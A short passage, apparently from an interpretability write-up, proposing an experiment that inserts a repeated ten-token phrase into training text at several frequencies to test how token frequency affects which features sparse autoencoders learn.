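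An experiment could also test the frequency argument. One could insert the same ten-token phrase into deduplicated text until it fills 0.1%, 1% or 5% of tokens, then train SAEs with several seeds at each level. If the argument is right, phrase-specific latents should become more common as the phrase's share grows, and latents for rare features should begin to disappear. Training on one layer of a small model would be enough for a first test.
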